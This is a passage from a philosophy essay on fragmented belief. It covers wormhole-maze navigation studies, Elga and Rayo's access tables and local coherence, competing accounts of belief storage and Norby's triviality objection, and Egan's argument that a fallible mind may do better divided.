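Each participant explored for eight minutes and then practised walking from home to every object along the direct paths, which avoided the wormholes. This practice gave them enough information to build a correct flat map of the objects' positions in the room. People learned the wormhole maze about as quickly as the ordinary one, taking 1.77 attempts per object compared with 1.61. Thirteen others, split almost evenly between the two mazes, never learned theirs well enough to continue.

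In one test, participants walked from object to object along the corridors. Those in the wormhole maze took a wormhole shortcut on 84% of the trials where one was available. The control group took the corresponding corridors, which did not shorten their route, 28% of the time.

The other test involved shortcuts. Participants walked through the corridors to one object, the hedges vanished, and they then walked straight towards where they thought another object was. Ten people in each group did this. They were off by an average of 4 degrees in the ordinary maze and 37 degrees in the wormhole maze. The error in the wormhole maze was towards where the wormhole would have put the object, and a person guided entirely by the wormhole would have been off by 45 degrees.

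Walks in opposite directions between the same two objects were no more consistent. A person's path from the bookcase to the cactus should be the reverse of their path from the cactus to the bookcase, but the directions were off by about 9 degrees in the ordinary maze and 75 in the wormhole maze. If we use the true angle at home, the angles of the triangle between home and the two objects added up to about 255 degrees in the wormhole maze, instead of the 180 degrees of a flat triangle.

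None of these participants reported noticing a wormhole or anything else odd about the space, and they willingly drew sketch maps of it in which no paths crossed. Warren and colleagues suggest that people keep track of how far they have walked and turned, but reset the count whenever they recognise a place. On this account, a walker who sees the cactus starts again from there without checking whether it is where it ought to be.

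In a second experiment, 11 people took shortcuts from one object to a group of three. The middle object was near the exit of a wormhole. In 66% of cases, people walked towards the middle object on the wrong side of one of its neighbours, as though the wormhole had folded that part of the maze over. One person mentioned "wrinkles" in the environment.

### A network with labels

Warren and colleagues concluded that people store a **labelled graph**. Here, a graph is a network of places joined by paths, like the map of the London Underground, which passengers can use to get about even though its distances and directions are badly wrong. The labels give each path a rough length and each junction a rough angle. The graph has no common set of coordinates, so the lengths and angles around a loop need not be consistent.

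Even a network without labels gives a traveller more than a list of routes. Chrastil and Warren's *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (2014) describes a visitor who returns to the hotel after hours of wandering through a new city and remembers a coffee shop from about halfway. If the visitor had learned only the route, they would have to repeat all its twists and turns to return there, but if they had learned the network, they could take a shorter way, even if they had never walked those streets in that order.

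Labels are needed to explain shortcuts, because without any lengths or angles, people in the maze would have set off in no particular direction once the hedges vanished. People can use these labels to work out a shortcut by adding up the legs of a route they know. If that route goes through a wormhole, the sum gives a shortcut that is wrong in the direction that Warren and colleagues found.

They also considered the objection that people just had a blurred flat map. Blur would explain why each person's shortcuts varied by around 30 degrees in both mazes, but not why the errors in one maze leaned so heavily towards the wormholes. People could not have been averaging the two positions of each object either, because that would have sent them about halfway to the wormhole position. They went 83% of the way in the first experiment and 94% in the second.

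### Can a bent map do as well?

Widdowson and Wang (2022), in *Human spatial learning strategies in wormhole virtual environments*, object that Warren and colleagues tested the wrong flat map. Warren and colleagues compared the labelled graph with a map that put each object where it really was in the room. But a person who tried to fit a wormhole maze onto a flat map would have to distort the layout, and there are many ways to do that. Widdowson and Wang draw a flat map of a simple maze with one wormhole, keeping all the lengths correct but changing the angles. On this map, three objects that should appear in the order A, B, C appear as A, C, B. So a person who walks to the wrong side of a neighbouring object could still be using a flat map.

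They also point out that an object's "real" position depends on an arbitrary choice by the programmer. Cutting a piece off the plan at one end of a wormhole and attaching it at the other moves the wormhole on the plan, but the maze looks and feels exactly the same to anyone walking through it. In one example, the direction from one object to another is a 45-degree diagonal on one plan and about 15 degrees from vertical on the other.

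To see how people would distort a map, Widdowson and Wang had 29 students explore four square tunnel mazes on a desktop computer and then lay out the landmarks on a flat screen. One maze was ordinary. In the other three, a portal made one side 50% shorter or longer than it should have been. Some students kept the lengths about right and distorted the corner angles, and others did the opposite. Each student tended to make the same choice across the impossible mazes, and nearly all of them kept the corridors straight. Because the task required a flat map, the results cannot show whether the students had one in mind beforehand. Widdowson and Wang say their data do not decide between the theories.

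Their objection also has some force against the 255-degree triangles. Participants walked from home to the first object along the corridors, so they needed to know which path to take but not its angle to the others. Someone who thought the paths to the cactus and the bookcase were only 15 degrees apart could still have a flat map, since that leaves 165 degrees for the other two corners. But this would be a drastic mistake, because the paths are really 90 degrees apart. The sketch maps are also evidence against it, since they kept the paths spread out around home like spokes.

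Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, tested a bent map directly. They took a labelled graph of the wormhole maze and looked for the positions on a flat surface that best matched its labels. The same method applied to the courier's three legs, which miss by two blocks, moves each leg two-thirds of a block south. This is the least distorting repair by the usual measure, the sum of the squared changes, and it leaves the map slightly wrong about every leg. Baumann and Mallot compared their bent map with the labelled graph on the data that Warren and colleagues had collected, and the two predicted people's shortcuts equally well.

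Other evidence favours a looser structure. Glennerster (2020), in *Pointing errors in non-metric virtual environments*, had people point to things in scenes with wormholes. He compared a model in which people represent the scene as one distorted space with one in which separate regions can also rotate independently, so that they no longer fit together. The model with rotating regions fitted the pointing data best.

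More experiments of the same kind may not settle the matter. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* notes that the labels on a graph can become more accurate with experience, until a person with a graph points as well as a person with a flat map. The two theories then predict the same pointing in an ordinary town. Their predictions differ most for impossible places, but that is also where it is least clear what a flat map would look like.

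### Incoherent relative to what?

The courier's reports are globally incoherent relative to flat maps but not relative to labelled graphs, since a graph with his three legs as its labels fits everything he said. Both verdicts are correct, so a claim that behaviour is incoherent is incomplete unless it specifies a kind of model.

The triangle with three right angles makes the same point without relying on approximate distances. The corners of a flat triangle can't add up to 270 degrees, but those of a triangle on a globe can. A path from the North Pole straight down to the equator, a quarter of the way round it, and straight back to the pole forms three right angles. Widdowson and Wang urge researchers to distinguish judgements that conflict only with flatness from those that break the rules any measure of distance must obey, such as judging that a distance changes with the direction of travel.

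An observer who finds that no flat map fits can always try a more permissive model, such as a curved surface, a labelled graph, a bare network or a list of separate routes. The observer can also keep a single model by treating the context as part of the world it describes. But a more permissive model rules out less. Some labelled graph would have matched any lengths and directions the courier gave for his three legs, so the match is no evidence that he has such a graph in his head. The wormhole maze results supported the graph because Warren and colleagues added a rule for turning labels into shortcuts, by way of the nearest wormhole, and the rule predicted an error of 45 degrees.

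The wormhole maze is also unusual because no correct flat map of it exists. The participants' labels were roughly right about the paths they had walked, and their behaviour failed to fit a flat map partly because they had learned their surroundings well. That explanation doesn't apply to Lewis or the resident, since Princeton and the resident's town do have correct flat maps.

### Conflicting beliefs about seeing

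Beliefs about things other than maps can also fail to fit together. Allen, Fischer and Engelhardt (2026), in *Direct or Indirect Realism?*, studied what laypeople believe about eyesight. Philosophers have long argued over whether someone who looks at a tomato sees just the tomato (direct realism) or a mental image that the tomato causes (indirect realism). They usually assume that common sense favours direct realism.

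Allen and colleagues asked 500 people in Britain, and then another 319, to rate statements of both views on a seven-point scale. The two views were about equally popular. Between 13% and 26% of people agreed with both, depending on the sample and the method of classifying them. Participants also watched short animations, including one in which an arrow travels from an apple to an eye and a picture of the apple then appears on a screen inside the head. Some people who had endorsed only direct realism when rating the statements understood this animation and called it accurate. Including them raises the share who accepted both views to between 21% and 31%.

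People can agree with a survey statement without believing it, particularly when few of them have ever wondered about the question. The researchers therefore gave the survey twice, about four weeks apart. For the 93 people in the final comparison, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.75, which is too stable for answers made up on the spot. The researchers also tested whether the views affected reasoning. In one task, 59 people read about a man whose brain a scientist has secretly moved to a vat and fed with its usual signals, and then said how confident they were that this had not happened to them. Those who agreed that sight tells us only how things look tended to be less confident (a correlation of −0.44). But neither view predicted whether people would say that a man hallucinating a tiger "sees" a tiger.

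If two claims cannot both be true, being more than half confident in each is globally incoherent, because coherent credences in them sum to at most 1. But a rating just above the middle of a seven-point scale is weaker than that, and the simplest of the classifications counted anyone whose average ratings for both views were above the midpoint, so it may have included people who were only undecided. Well over half of those who endorsed both views judged them incompatible when asked, but the rest did not, and may have been using "see" in two senses. The true share of people with contradictory beliefs is therefore probably lower than the headline figures.

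The study also suggests how large the fragments are. If people had one complete theory of sight in each of two fragments, they would tend to accept or reject all the parts of a theory together. For the three component claims of direct realism, 75% did so, but only 59% did for the three claims of indirect realism, and 25% accepted just one of those. Allen and colleagues infer that people store small clusters of beliefs about sight. A model with one fragment for each complete theory would misdescribe many of them.

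## Saying which beliefs guide which actions, and the charge of triviality

A list of an agent's fragments, whatever their size, is not enough to predict what the agent will do. Lewis and his imaginary twin had the same two pictures of Princeton but used them in opposite places, so they pointed in different directions. Elga and Rayo describe a similar pair of witnesses to a crime. One confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but just as confidently describes a fat face with no beard to a police artist. The other does the reverse. Each could be said to believe both that the man had a beard and that he had none, but a detective who knew only that could not tell which witness would pick a bearded suspect out of a line-up. Calling them unsure would be worse, because neither hesitates, as an unsure person would.

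### Access tables

Before anyone could search telephone numbers online, hackers prized "reverse phone books", which listed the same names and numbers as ordinary phone books but sorted them by number. A hacker who had a number could find the name that went with it in seconds, while finding it in an ordinary phone book could mean reading hundreds of pages.

Elga and Rayo think human memory is often like this. For example, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, whom he rarely sees. He immediately says that she lives in apartment 23-H if someone mentions her name, but he can't answer if someone asks who lives in 23-H. Elga and Rayo describe him with an **access table**. Each row pairs an elicitation condition (a kind of choice situation) with the information available to him in it.

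| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Given a name, asked for the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Given an apartment, asked for the name | Nothing relevant |

The table predicts that Jack could deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden but could not greet her by name through her door.

As with Lucille and Gretl's name, neither having the belief nor lacking it would explain both of Jack's responses. A theorist could say that he acquires the belief only when he hears Beatrice Ogden's name, but something about him beforehand must explain why the name brings the apartment to mind so fast. If that something is a memory, the theorist has to add which questions prompt Jack to recall it, and this amounts to an access table.

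Lewis's table needs two rows.

| Elicitation condition | Information available to Lewis |
|---|---|
| Finding his way on Nassau Street | The street and the railway both run east–west |
| Finding his way on the train | The street and the railway both run north–south |

His twin's table has the two right-hand entries swapped.

Places don't work as conditions for every agent. Ron, who plays chess well but gives bad advice, needs one row for choosing his own moves and another for advising. Most cyclists similarly need one row for riding and another for explaining how to ride. To turn right, a rider typically starts by steering left. Competent cyclists do this all the time, but most describe the opposite when they explain how to turn.

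An access table doesn't specify how information becomes available. A row can include information that the person works out on the spot, as long as they do it fast enough to act on it. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from the logician Rohit Parikh. A customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it after the order came in.

### Acting on the current row

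To get predictions from a table, a theorist needs a rule linking rows to actions. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* applies ordinary expected utility to one row at a time. If P_c is the credence function on the row for elicitation condition c, a person in condition c should choose the action with the highest expected utility according to P_c. For someone whose table has only one row, this is standard decision theory.

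Suppose that Lewis's credence that the street runs east–west is 0.9 when he is on the street and 0.1 when he is on the train, and that a ticket pays £10 if the street does run east–west. The ticket is worth £9 to him on the street and £1 on the train. He would buy it for £8 on the street and sell it for £2 on the train, losing £6. The rule allows both trades because it compares each action with one consistent picture and doesn't require the pictures to agree.

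The rule also needs a restriction on what can go in a row. In an example from Elga and Rayo, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. He should obviously look at it. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so Watson would already be certain of the answer, and reaching for the note would be wasted effort.

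If Watson's credences could break the laws of probability freely, he could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which would be plainly unreasonable. The natural compromise is to require his credences to respect obvious implications but not unobvious ones.

No single credence function can do this. To respect an implication is to give the conclusion at least as much credence as the premise. Suppose A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. Writing q for his credences, respecting every step means that

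q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).

It follows that q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), however hard it is to see that A₁ implies Aₙ. Long proofs consist of steps like these, so anyone who respects all the obvious steps at once respects the whole proof.

With several rows, a theorist can spread the steps out. Elga and Rayo's condition of **local coherence** applies to each row separately, and only to the sentences the person is attending to in that condition. For any two such sentences A and B, the row must satisfy

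- P(not A) = 1 − P(A),
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),
- P(A and B) is no greater than P(A) or P(B).

(It must also give probability 1 to a logically true sentence, which they include for technical convenience.) Watson must therefore respect each obvious step on some row, but no row has to contain the whole proof. Each row still obeys the laws of probability, which is possible because Watson's credence concerns whether a *sentence* is true, and there are possible worlds in which people use "and" and "or" differently.

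The condition is still demanding. In an example that Elga and Rayo credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player wonders whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The chances are 4/52 for an ace, 13/52 for a heart and 1/52 for both. Local coherence requires the player to immediately assign a probability of exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart", though a sensible person might need a moment to work that out. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limitation and doubt that any neat formula captures what real people find obvious.

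Local coherence doesn't resolve the conflict in Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. Each of his rows is already consistent, and the condition doesn't require different rows to agree about streets.

### Dividing by question or by storage

Elga and Rayo leave the choice of elicitation conditions to the theorist. Yalcin is more specific in *Belief As Question-Sensitive* (2018), proposing that belief is relative to a question, and that a question is a way of sorting possible worlds into groups, one for each answer. "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" sorts worlds by where she lives, and "Who lives in 23-H?" sorts them by who lives in that apartment. Jack has an answer to only one of these questions.

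This model also fits Lewis's case. He has one answer to how the street runs, another to how the railway runs, and a third to whether they are parallel, and he gets into difficulty only if someone asks all three together. The model also suggests why place matters, since someone on Nassau Street who wants to find north will naturally ask how the street runs. Egan thinks it fits Ron's case too, presumably because playing and advising raise different questions.

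The witness is a harder case, because "What did he look like?" seems to be the same question whether she is looking at a line-up or helping the artist, yet she gives two answers. To separate the two answers, the theorist has to add the task to the question, as an access table does. A theory of this kind also needs a rule for which questions bear on which choices. The philosopher Daniel Hoek has proposed one as part of a theory in which beliefs form a web of questions and answers, but Kipper and colleagues (2024) object in *Idle Questions* that it ties action to belief too rigidly.

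Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) argue in *The Fragmentation of Belief* that fragments are real stores of information in memory. Each store is consistent, but different stores can contradict each other or contain copies of the same belief. People search for a store by its heading, which is usually the place where they learned what is in it. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert will recall it faster after a reminder of Bar Bert. If their current surroundings don't lead them to the right store, people search by other things they have noticed, then try whatever store they used recently, and finally the largest one.

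Some of the evidence for this comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room to expect food when a bell rings. In another room, the experimenter rings the bell without food until the dog stops salivating. Back in the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. Similar relapses occur even after 160 trials of unlearning. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the later training did not change the store the dog had formed in the first room.

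They also cite a 1994 experiment in which people read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth reported oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the next message corrected this. Over 90% of participants later remembered the correction. Yet 90% of those who had seen it still referred to the paint or gas when answering questions such as why the fire was so intense. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that these participants believed both the report and its correction. This is possible, but the correction gave no other cause for the fire, so some participants may have used the only explanation they had without quite believing it.

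Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite evidence from repeated guesses, but it is weaker than they suggest. When people guess a quantity twice, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, the average of the two guesses tends to be closer to the truth than either guess alone, especially if three weeks separate them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think this is because the guesses come from different stores. But the average would also be more accurate if each guess were a random draw from a single credence function, because averaging reduces random error. The longer delay might help simply because people have forgotten their first guess.

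Bendaña and Mandelbaum do not claim to have proved their theory. They suspect the truth lies somewhere between separate stores and a single connected web.

### Which fragments new evidence reaches

The three proposals differ most over learning. Egan argues that new evidence can't usually change every fragment. If it did, watching *The Sound of Music* once more would let Lucille recall Gretl's name for any purpose, and her fragments would grow more alike with everything she learned. We also couldn't explain how she came to be divided about the name, since she learned it from evidence. Egan therefore wants a description of a person's total belief state to include what sort of evidence each fragment responds to.

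Elga and Rayo's later paper takes the opposite view of logic. Moriarty offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a long, complicated sentence about the weather is true. One half amounts to "it is sunny" and the other to "it is windy but not sunny", so the sentence can't be true, but Watson doesn't see this at a glance. He works through it piece by piece, and each time he sees how a piece works, every row of his table is updated with the result. Eventually all the rows give the sentence a probability of zero, and he turns down the bet. Elga and Rayo call this a toy model and expect a fuller one to update only some of the rows. That change is needed because, in the toy model, a student who had followed a proof once would have all its steps ready in every later exam.

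On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, people normally update one store at a time, and which store they update depends on where they are and what they have just been thinking about. In an experiment they cite, participants memorised 20 objects from a blue basket and later learned a second set laid out on a table. Before learning the second set, some participants returned to the same room and talked about the earlier session. When these participants tried to recall the first set, they included many objects from the second, but they did not include objects from the first set when recalling the second. Participants who learned the second set in a new room with a new experimenter mixed up far fewer objects, and did so about equally in both directions. One would expect this if the reminder reopened the first store and the new objects went into it.

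Suppose a fellow passenger on the train tells Lewis that the tracks run northeast. We can't predict from an access table alone which of its rows will change. If beliefs are tied to questions, we would naturally expect him to give a new answer about the tracks wherever he is, and his old answer about the street. If they are tied to stores, the news changes the whole picture of Princeton that he uses on the train. Back on Nassau Street, he points across it just as before, until somebody mentions the railway. The mention would open both stores at once, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that people then merge the two and delete or set aside the weaker belief.

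Lewis's case doesn't quite fit this. When he put his fragments together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest. Neither fragment contained this compromise, so deleting the weaker belief could not have produced it.

### Norby's objection

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is meant to explain. His example is a man called Magellan, who has conflicting beliefs about which way Apple Street and Banana Street run, and who gives different directions depending on which belief he is using.

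1. Fragments match no division that psychologists have found in the mind.
2. So when a philosopher says that a fragment is "active", this can only mean that it is guiding what the person thinks and does.
3. The law meant to connect belief with action is that if you believe P, you will act as if P is true whenever the fragment containing P is active. Given the second premise, this means that you will act as if P is true whenever you are acting as if the contents of that fragment, including P, are true. It tells us nothing.
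4. A theorist could add the actual circumstances in which people use each belief. But then those circumstances would make the predictions, and the theorist could drop the fragments.
5. A weaker law says that if you believe P, you will act as if P is true in *some* circumstances. But this is also true of claims that people go along with and don't believe.
6. So fragments do not help to explain how belief leads to action.

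Norby supports the first premise with facts about memory. Whether people recall something depends on how recently they last recalled it, how often they have rehearsed it and what cues are around. You might fail to name the capital of Oregon but succeed if someone gives you the letters "Sal". These factors can affect one memory without affecting others in the same system. Facts about animals seem to belong to a different system from facts about tools, but a picture of an octopus can bring to mind facts about octopuses and none about spiders. Someone might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A philosopher would have to put these beliefs in more than one fragment, though they all belong to the animal system.

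Bendaña and Mandelbaum can reply that stores are smaller than systems. On their view, any concept that matters to a person can become a heading, so "octopus" and "spider" could each have a store. But this reply makes the fourth premise more pressing, because if every cue can have its own heading, a list of cues would predict recall as well as the stores do.

Elga and Rayo don't need to dispute the first premise, because they never claimed that rows match parts of the mind. They can reject the step to the third. "Given an apartment number and asked for a name" describes a situation that an observer can recognise before Jack answers. A table built from such conditions can turn out to be wrong, so it can't be trivial in the way that Norby's law is. The fourth premise remains, along with the question of whether the right-hand column of the table contributes anything.

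### When a table predicts more than a list

Elga and Rayo accept that a table with very fine conditions would merely list dispositions. They want conditions fine enough to account for as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe that behaviour systematically.

Counting the resident's dispositions shows why the balance matters. Suppose she knows 20 places in her town. A stranger could ask her the way from any of them to any other, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 questions. If she has one picture of the town when she is on foot and another when she is driving, a list of her dispositions to answer would have 760 entries, and knowing some of them would not help an observer fill in the others.

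An access table for her has two rows, with a map on each. An observer can draw a map of 20 places from 19 answers, such as the direction from the station to each of the other places. The observer can therefore fill in the whole table from 38 answers and use it to predict her other 722. If she were picking one of four compass directions at random each time, the chance of ten correct predictions in a row would be less than one in a million.

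At the other extreme, a table with 760 rows, one for each question, would fit any answers she gave and predict nothing. Norby has this table in mind.

A row with only two of the resident's directions may also predict too little to test, as with the courier's first two legs. For the same reason, two rows will always fit her three conflicting answers about the library and the market. The observer can put any one answer on one row and the other two on the other, and has no reason to prefer any of the three resulting tables.

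The observer should therefore choose the conditions before looking at the answers. There are more than half a million ways to sort 20 answers into two rows, and someone who tried them all might well find one that fits by luck. "On foot" and "driving" are good conditions because an observer could have written them down in advance and tested them on new questions.

This answers Norby's fourth premise for some tables. The observer can use the condition "on foot" to predict when the resident will use a certain map, but needs the map itself to predict which way she will send people, and would lose all 722 predictions without it. Norby is still right about any fragment that a philosopher introduces to explain one puzzling action and never uses again. The friend who went upstairs to check email in a power cut is close to such a case, unless the same person makes similar mistakes about other appliances.

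Egan calls the threat of triviality an open and urgent problem, and mentions two ways to limit the number of fragments. One, which includes Elga and Rayo's balance, draws the limits from general standards for interpreting people. The other, which Bendaña and Mandelbaum adopt, requires fragments to correspond to real structures in the mind. This gives the observer independent reasons, such as where the person learned something, for dividing the contexts one way rather than another. But it makes the account depend on a theory of memory that could be false. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* presents this as a dilemma in which fragments risk either explaining very little or conflicting with the evidence.

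### Belief and going along with something

Norby illustrates his fifth premise with a conversation in which a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. The listener knows that the tooth isn't gold, but she doesn't correct him, and she also says "the man with the gold tooth" to keep the conversation moving. In some circumstances, then, she acts as if the tooth were gold. If acting that way were enough for belief, she would believe that the tooth is gold.

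But her desires explain what she says. She wants to hear about the hat, and someone who wants that and believes the tooth *isn't* gold would talk the same way. If the friend stopped and offered her a bet on the tooth, she would bet against gold. Lewis, on the train, would bet that the tracks run north–south. An observer who takes her desires into account, as the as-if criterion requires, can therefore describe the listener with a single row.

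Elga and Rayo also reject the weaker law as an account of belief. Lewis counted people as believing whatever is true according to at least one of their fragments. A similar rule for rows would count someone stuck on a crossword entry ending in MT as confident that "dreamt" isn't an English word with that spelling, because her credence that it is one is low on the row she is using, even though she has known the word for years. Elga and Rayo instead say that people believe something when their *whole* table predicts enough of the behaviour we ordinarily expect from someone who believes it. This excludes the listener, who would show very little of that behaviour. Belief then has no sharp boundary, since they do not fix how much is enough.

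### Different attitudes in place of different fragments

Some philosophers explain divided behaviour by saying that only part of it comes from belief. Tamar Gendler uses the word **alief** for a more automatic state that can conflict with belief. One of her examples is a traveller who has left her wallet at home and borrows money from a friend. When the friend hands her the cash, she reaches for her wallet to put it in. She asked for the loan because she believed she didn't have her wallet, but she reached for it out of habit, despite this belief.

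Elga and Rayo point out that a simple access table would also account for the traveller's behaviour. But the table would not show that she took account of what she knew when she made her request and not when she reached for her wallet, a difference that alief captures. They add that tables may not suit some other cases of alief, in which the behaviour is less robust or is hard to justify by reasons. Alief doesn't fit Lewis, though, because he points deliberately in both places, and neither response is a reflex that he would disown.

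The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions to people are systematically racist. In his view, believing something means having a cluster of dispositions to act, speak and feel in certain ways. Juliet has only some of the dispositions that go with believing what she argues, so she is in a state of **in-between belief**. Schwitzgebel therefore doesn't have to decide whether her words or her actions show what she believes. But both witnesses are in between about the beard, so to predict their choices he would also have to say what each one does and when. Egan wonders how much the two approaches differ once someone adds those details.

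Some people also seem to believe a claim but hardly ever act on it. Some theorists think these people have a special kind of belief, whose function is to show loyalty to a group. Levy argues in *Belief and the failure to act or infer* that there is only one kind of belief and that the failures to act have simpler causes. People may have learned a claim from experts without learning what follows from it. Many who accept that all life has a common ancestor still reason about evolution in ways that conflict with that claim, because the subject is hard.

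People sometimes say things they don't believe. In one study, researchers showed people photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's first inauguration and Barack Obama's, and asked which showed more people. A substantial minority of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's crowd, but hardly anyone else did. Levy thinks they could see that it showed fewer people and chose it to express support. An access table with a special row for questions about Trump would fit their answers perfectly but be wrong about what they believed.

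## Why a fallible mind may do better divided

Egan's *Seeing and believing* (2008) argues that some ways of forming beliefs would make it better to be divided than unified, however much processing power a person had. There are reasons to think that some of ours work like that. Lewis's example can make divided beliefs look like a defect in every case, because he gave up both his pictures of Princeton for a better one once he put them together. On that view, division is excusable only because nobody can keep everything they know in mind at once.

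### Keeping a false belief in one place

Suppose a driver on a hot day, after weeks without rain, sees what looks like a pool of water on the road ahead. The mirage makes her believe the road is wet before she can compare that belief with anything else she knows.

If her mind is unified, the new belief has to fit with all the others. It hasn't rained, so she concludes that a water main has burst. She brakes, phones the water company and warns her passenger that the taps at home may be dry. She also had good reason to believe that the road was dry and that what looks like water on such a day is a mirage. Those beliefs conflict with the new one, so if she keeps it, she must give them up, and she loses the knowledge that would have shown her the mistake.

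If her mind is divided, the belief in the pool might reach only the fragment that guides her braking. She slows down but phones nobody, and a moment later she uses what she knows about hot roads to reject the belief.

In general terms, the argument is as follows.

1. Some of our belief-forming mechanisms, perception above all, produce beliefs immediately, and some of these beliefs are false.
2. In a unified mind, a false belief misdirects every action and every inference that it bears on.
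3. It also displaces well-supported beliefs that conflict with it.
4. In a divided mind, the false belief can stay in one fragment, where it does less damage. The well-supported beliefs survive in another fragment, and the person can use them to correct it.
5. So a mind with such mechanisms can do better divided.

More processing power wouldn't help the unified driver, who would only work out more consequences of the burst main.

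Egan also gives a simpler comparison. Suppose the evidence strongly supports P. One person has a unified mind that believes P is false, and another is split between believing P and having no view. The split mind is better because at least part of it follows the evidence. A unified mind that believed P would be better than both, but the argument is about people who can't have one because their mechanisms force the wrong belief on them. The argument therefore depends on whether its first step describes anyone.

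### Believing first and checking later

The first step resembles a theory of belief that psychologists trace to Spinoza, on which understanding a claim already means accepting it, and rejecting it takes further effort. On the rival view, which they trace to Descartes, a person first understands a claim and then accepts it, rejects it or suspends judgement. *Thinking is Believing* (Mandelbaum, 2014) defends a sweeping version of Spinoza's view, in which merely having a thought raises your credence in it to a level that would generally affect what you do. On this version, if someone warned you that every sentence on a list was false and then read you the list, you would still believe each sentence for a moment.

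If rejecting a claim takes effort and accepting it doesn't, distraction should interfere mainly with rejection. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues reported this effect in 1990. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* recounts that distracted people misremembered false statements as true far more often than they misremembered true statements as false. In a 1993 experiment, distracted participants read a police report that contained details labelled as false. They still recommended longer prison sentences when those details were incriminating and shorter ones when they were exculpatory.

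Later work has made this evidence look weaker. Suppose someone remembers 60% of the "true" labels and 60% of the "false" ones, and guesses "true" three-quarters of the time when they can't remember. They will get 90% of the true statements right (60% plus three-quarters of the other 40%) but only 70% of the false ones, and the gap comes entirely from guessing.

Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, showed 208 people 60 claims about invented brands, most with a badge saying that a consumer institute had found the claim true or false. If people mark only falsehoods in memory, as Spinoza's view suggests, they should remember "false" badges better than "true" ones. Nadarevic and Bell used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and found no significant difference in either of two groups. In the group that saw mostly true claims,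 the estimated chance of remembering the badge on a recognised claim was 0.62 for "true" and 0.66 for "false". In the group that saw mostly false claims, it was 0.61 and 0.57. But the test came some minutes after people read the claims, and nothing distracted them while they read, so they could have believed each claim briefly and then corrected themselves.

*Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of one of Gilbert's distraction experiments with claims that varied in plausibility. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible claims, which people seemed to take as false from the start. Ford and Nadarevic (2025) describe this reversal of the bias as only a trend in the data, but the absence of a bias towards "true" is still a problem for the idea that people accept every claim before they assess it.

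Other recent results favour Spinoza. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) reports three experiments in which people read false statements in settings where they had no reason to trust them, such as a true-or-false quiz. One false statement said that no American astronaut had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Afterwards, people were slightly more likely to reject true statements that conflicted with what they had read, such as the statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Familiarity, which can make a repeated statement seem truer, can't easily explain why a different statement would seem falser. The effect appeared in all three experiments, though in two of them it was only just distinguishable from zero.

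This result helps Egan by suggesting that people do pick up beliefs without meaning to. But it is also awkward for Egan, because it suggests that these beliefs affect judgements about other things, which division is supposed to prevent.

The mirage argument needs much less than Mandelbaum's theory. It would work if *seeing* something produced belief automatically, even if reading about it did not. The usual reason to doubt even this is that people can know they are seeing an illusion. An Ames room, for example, has slanting walls that make a person in one corner look like a giant. Someone looking through the peephole still sees a giant after learning the trick, but it seems natural to say that they don't believe there is one. Because of such cases, philosophers often dismiss an older theory, discussed in Quilty-Dunn's *Believing in Perceiving*, on which perceiving includes full-blown belief.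 A divided mind would remove the conflict, since a person could believe in the giant in one fragment and not in another. But if they never act as though there were a giant, the as-if criterion gives no reason to credit them with the belief.

The evidence therefore leaves open the possibility that some sights and some plausible statements produce belief before we can stop them, but it doesn't support the broader claim that we believe everything first and check it later. The argument also holds that if a mind did work this way, it could do better divided, and that claim doesn't depend on how the experiments turn out.

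### A sure loss of 50 cents

An agent with divided beliefs can lose money, as Lewis would if he bought a ticket on the street and sold it for less on the train. Suppose a gardener's credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.8 when she is in her garden and 0.3 when she is at her office. Under the rule in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains is worth 80 cents to her in the garden and 30 cents at the office.

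A bookmaker sells her the ticket for 80 cents in the garden and buys it back for 30 cents at the office, leaving her 50 cents poorer whether or not it rains. She would be indifferent to trading at exactly those prices, but if the bookmaker improved each price by a cent, she would be glad to trade and would lose 48 cents. Ten rounds at the original prices would cost her five dollars.

A gardener with a unified mind can lose the same amount if she buys at 80 cents, hears a better forecast and sells at 30. But nobody could have planned that loss without knowing what the forecast would say. The bookmaker can plan the divided gardener's loss knowing only where she is standing, and nothing about the weather.

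The bookmaker also has to know both of her credences, trade with her in both places, and either move her between them or wait until she goes to work. If he offers 50 cents in both places, she buys and sells at the same price and loses nothing. She may also notice that she is selling a ticket for 30 cents after buying it for 80, and if she asks herself why, that could bring the two fragments together. Someone like Ron, who plays chess well while giving bad advice, would be easier to exploit, because both of his fragments are active at once and nobody has to move him.

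The gardener can also lose money without a bookmaker. Before work, rain seems likely, so she doesn't water her seedlings. At the office, rain seems unlikely, so she rings a neighbour and pays him to water them.

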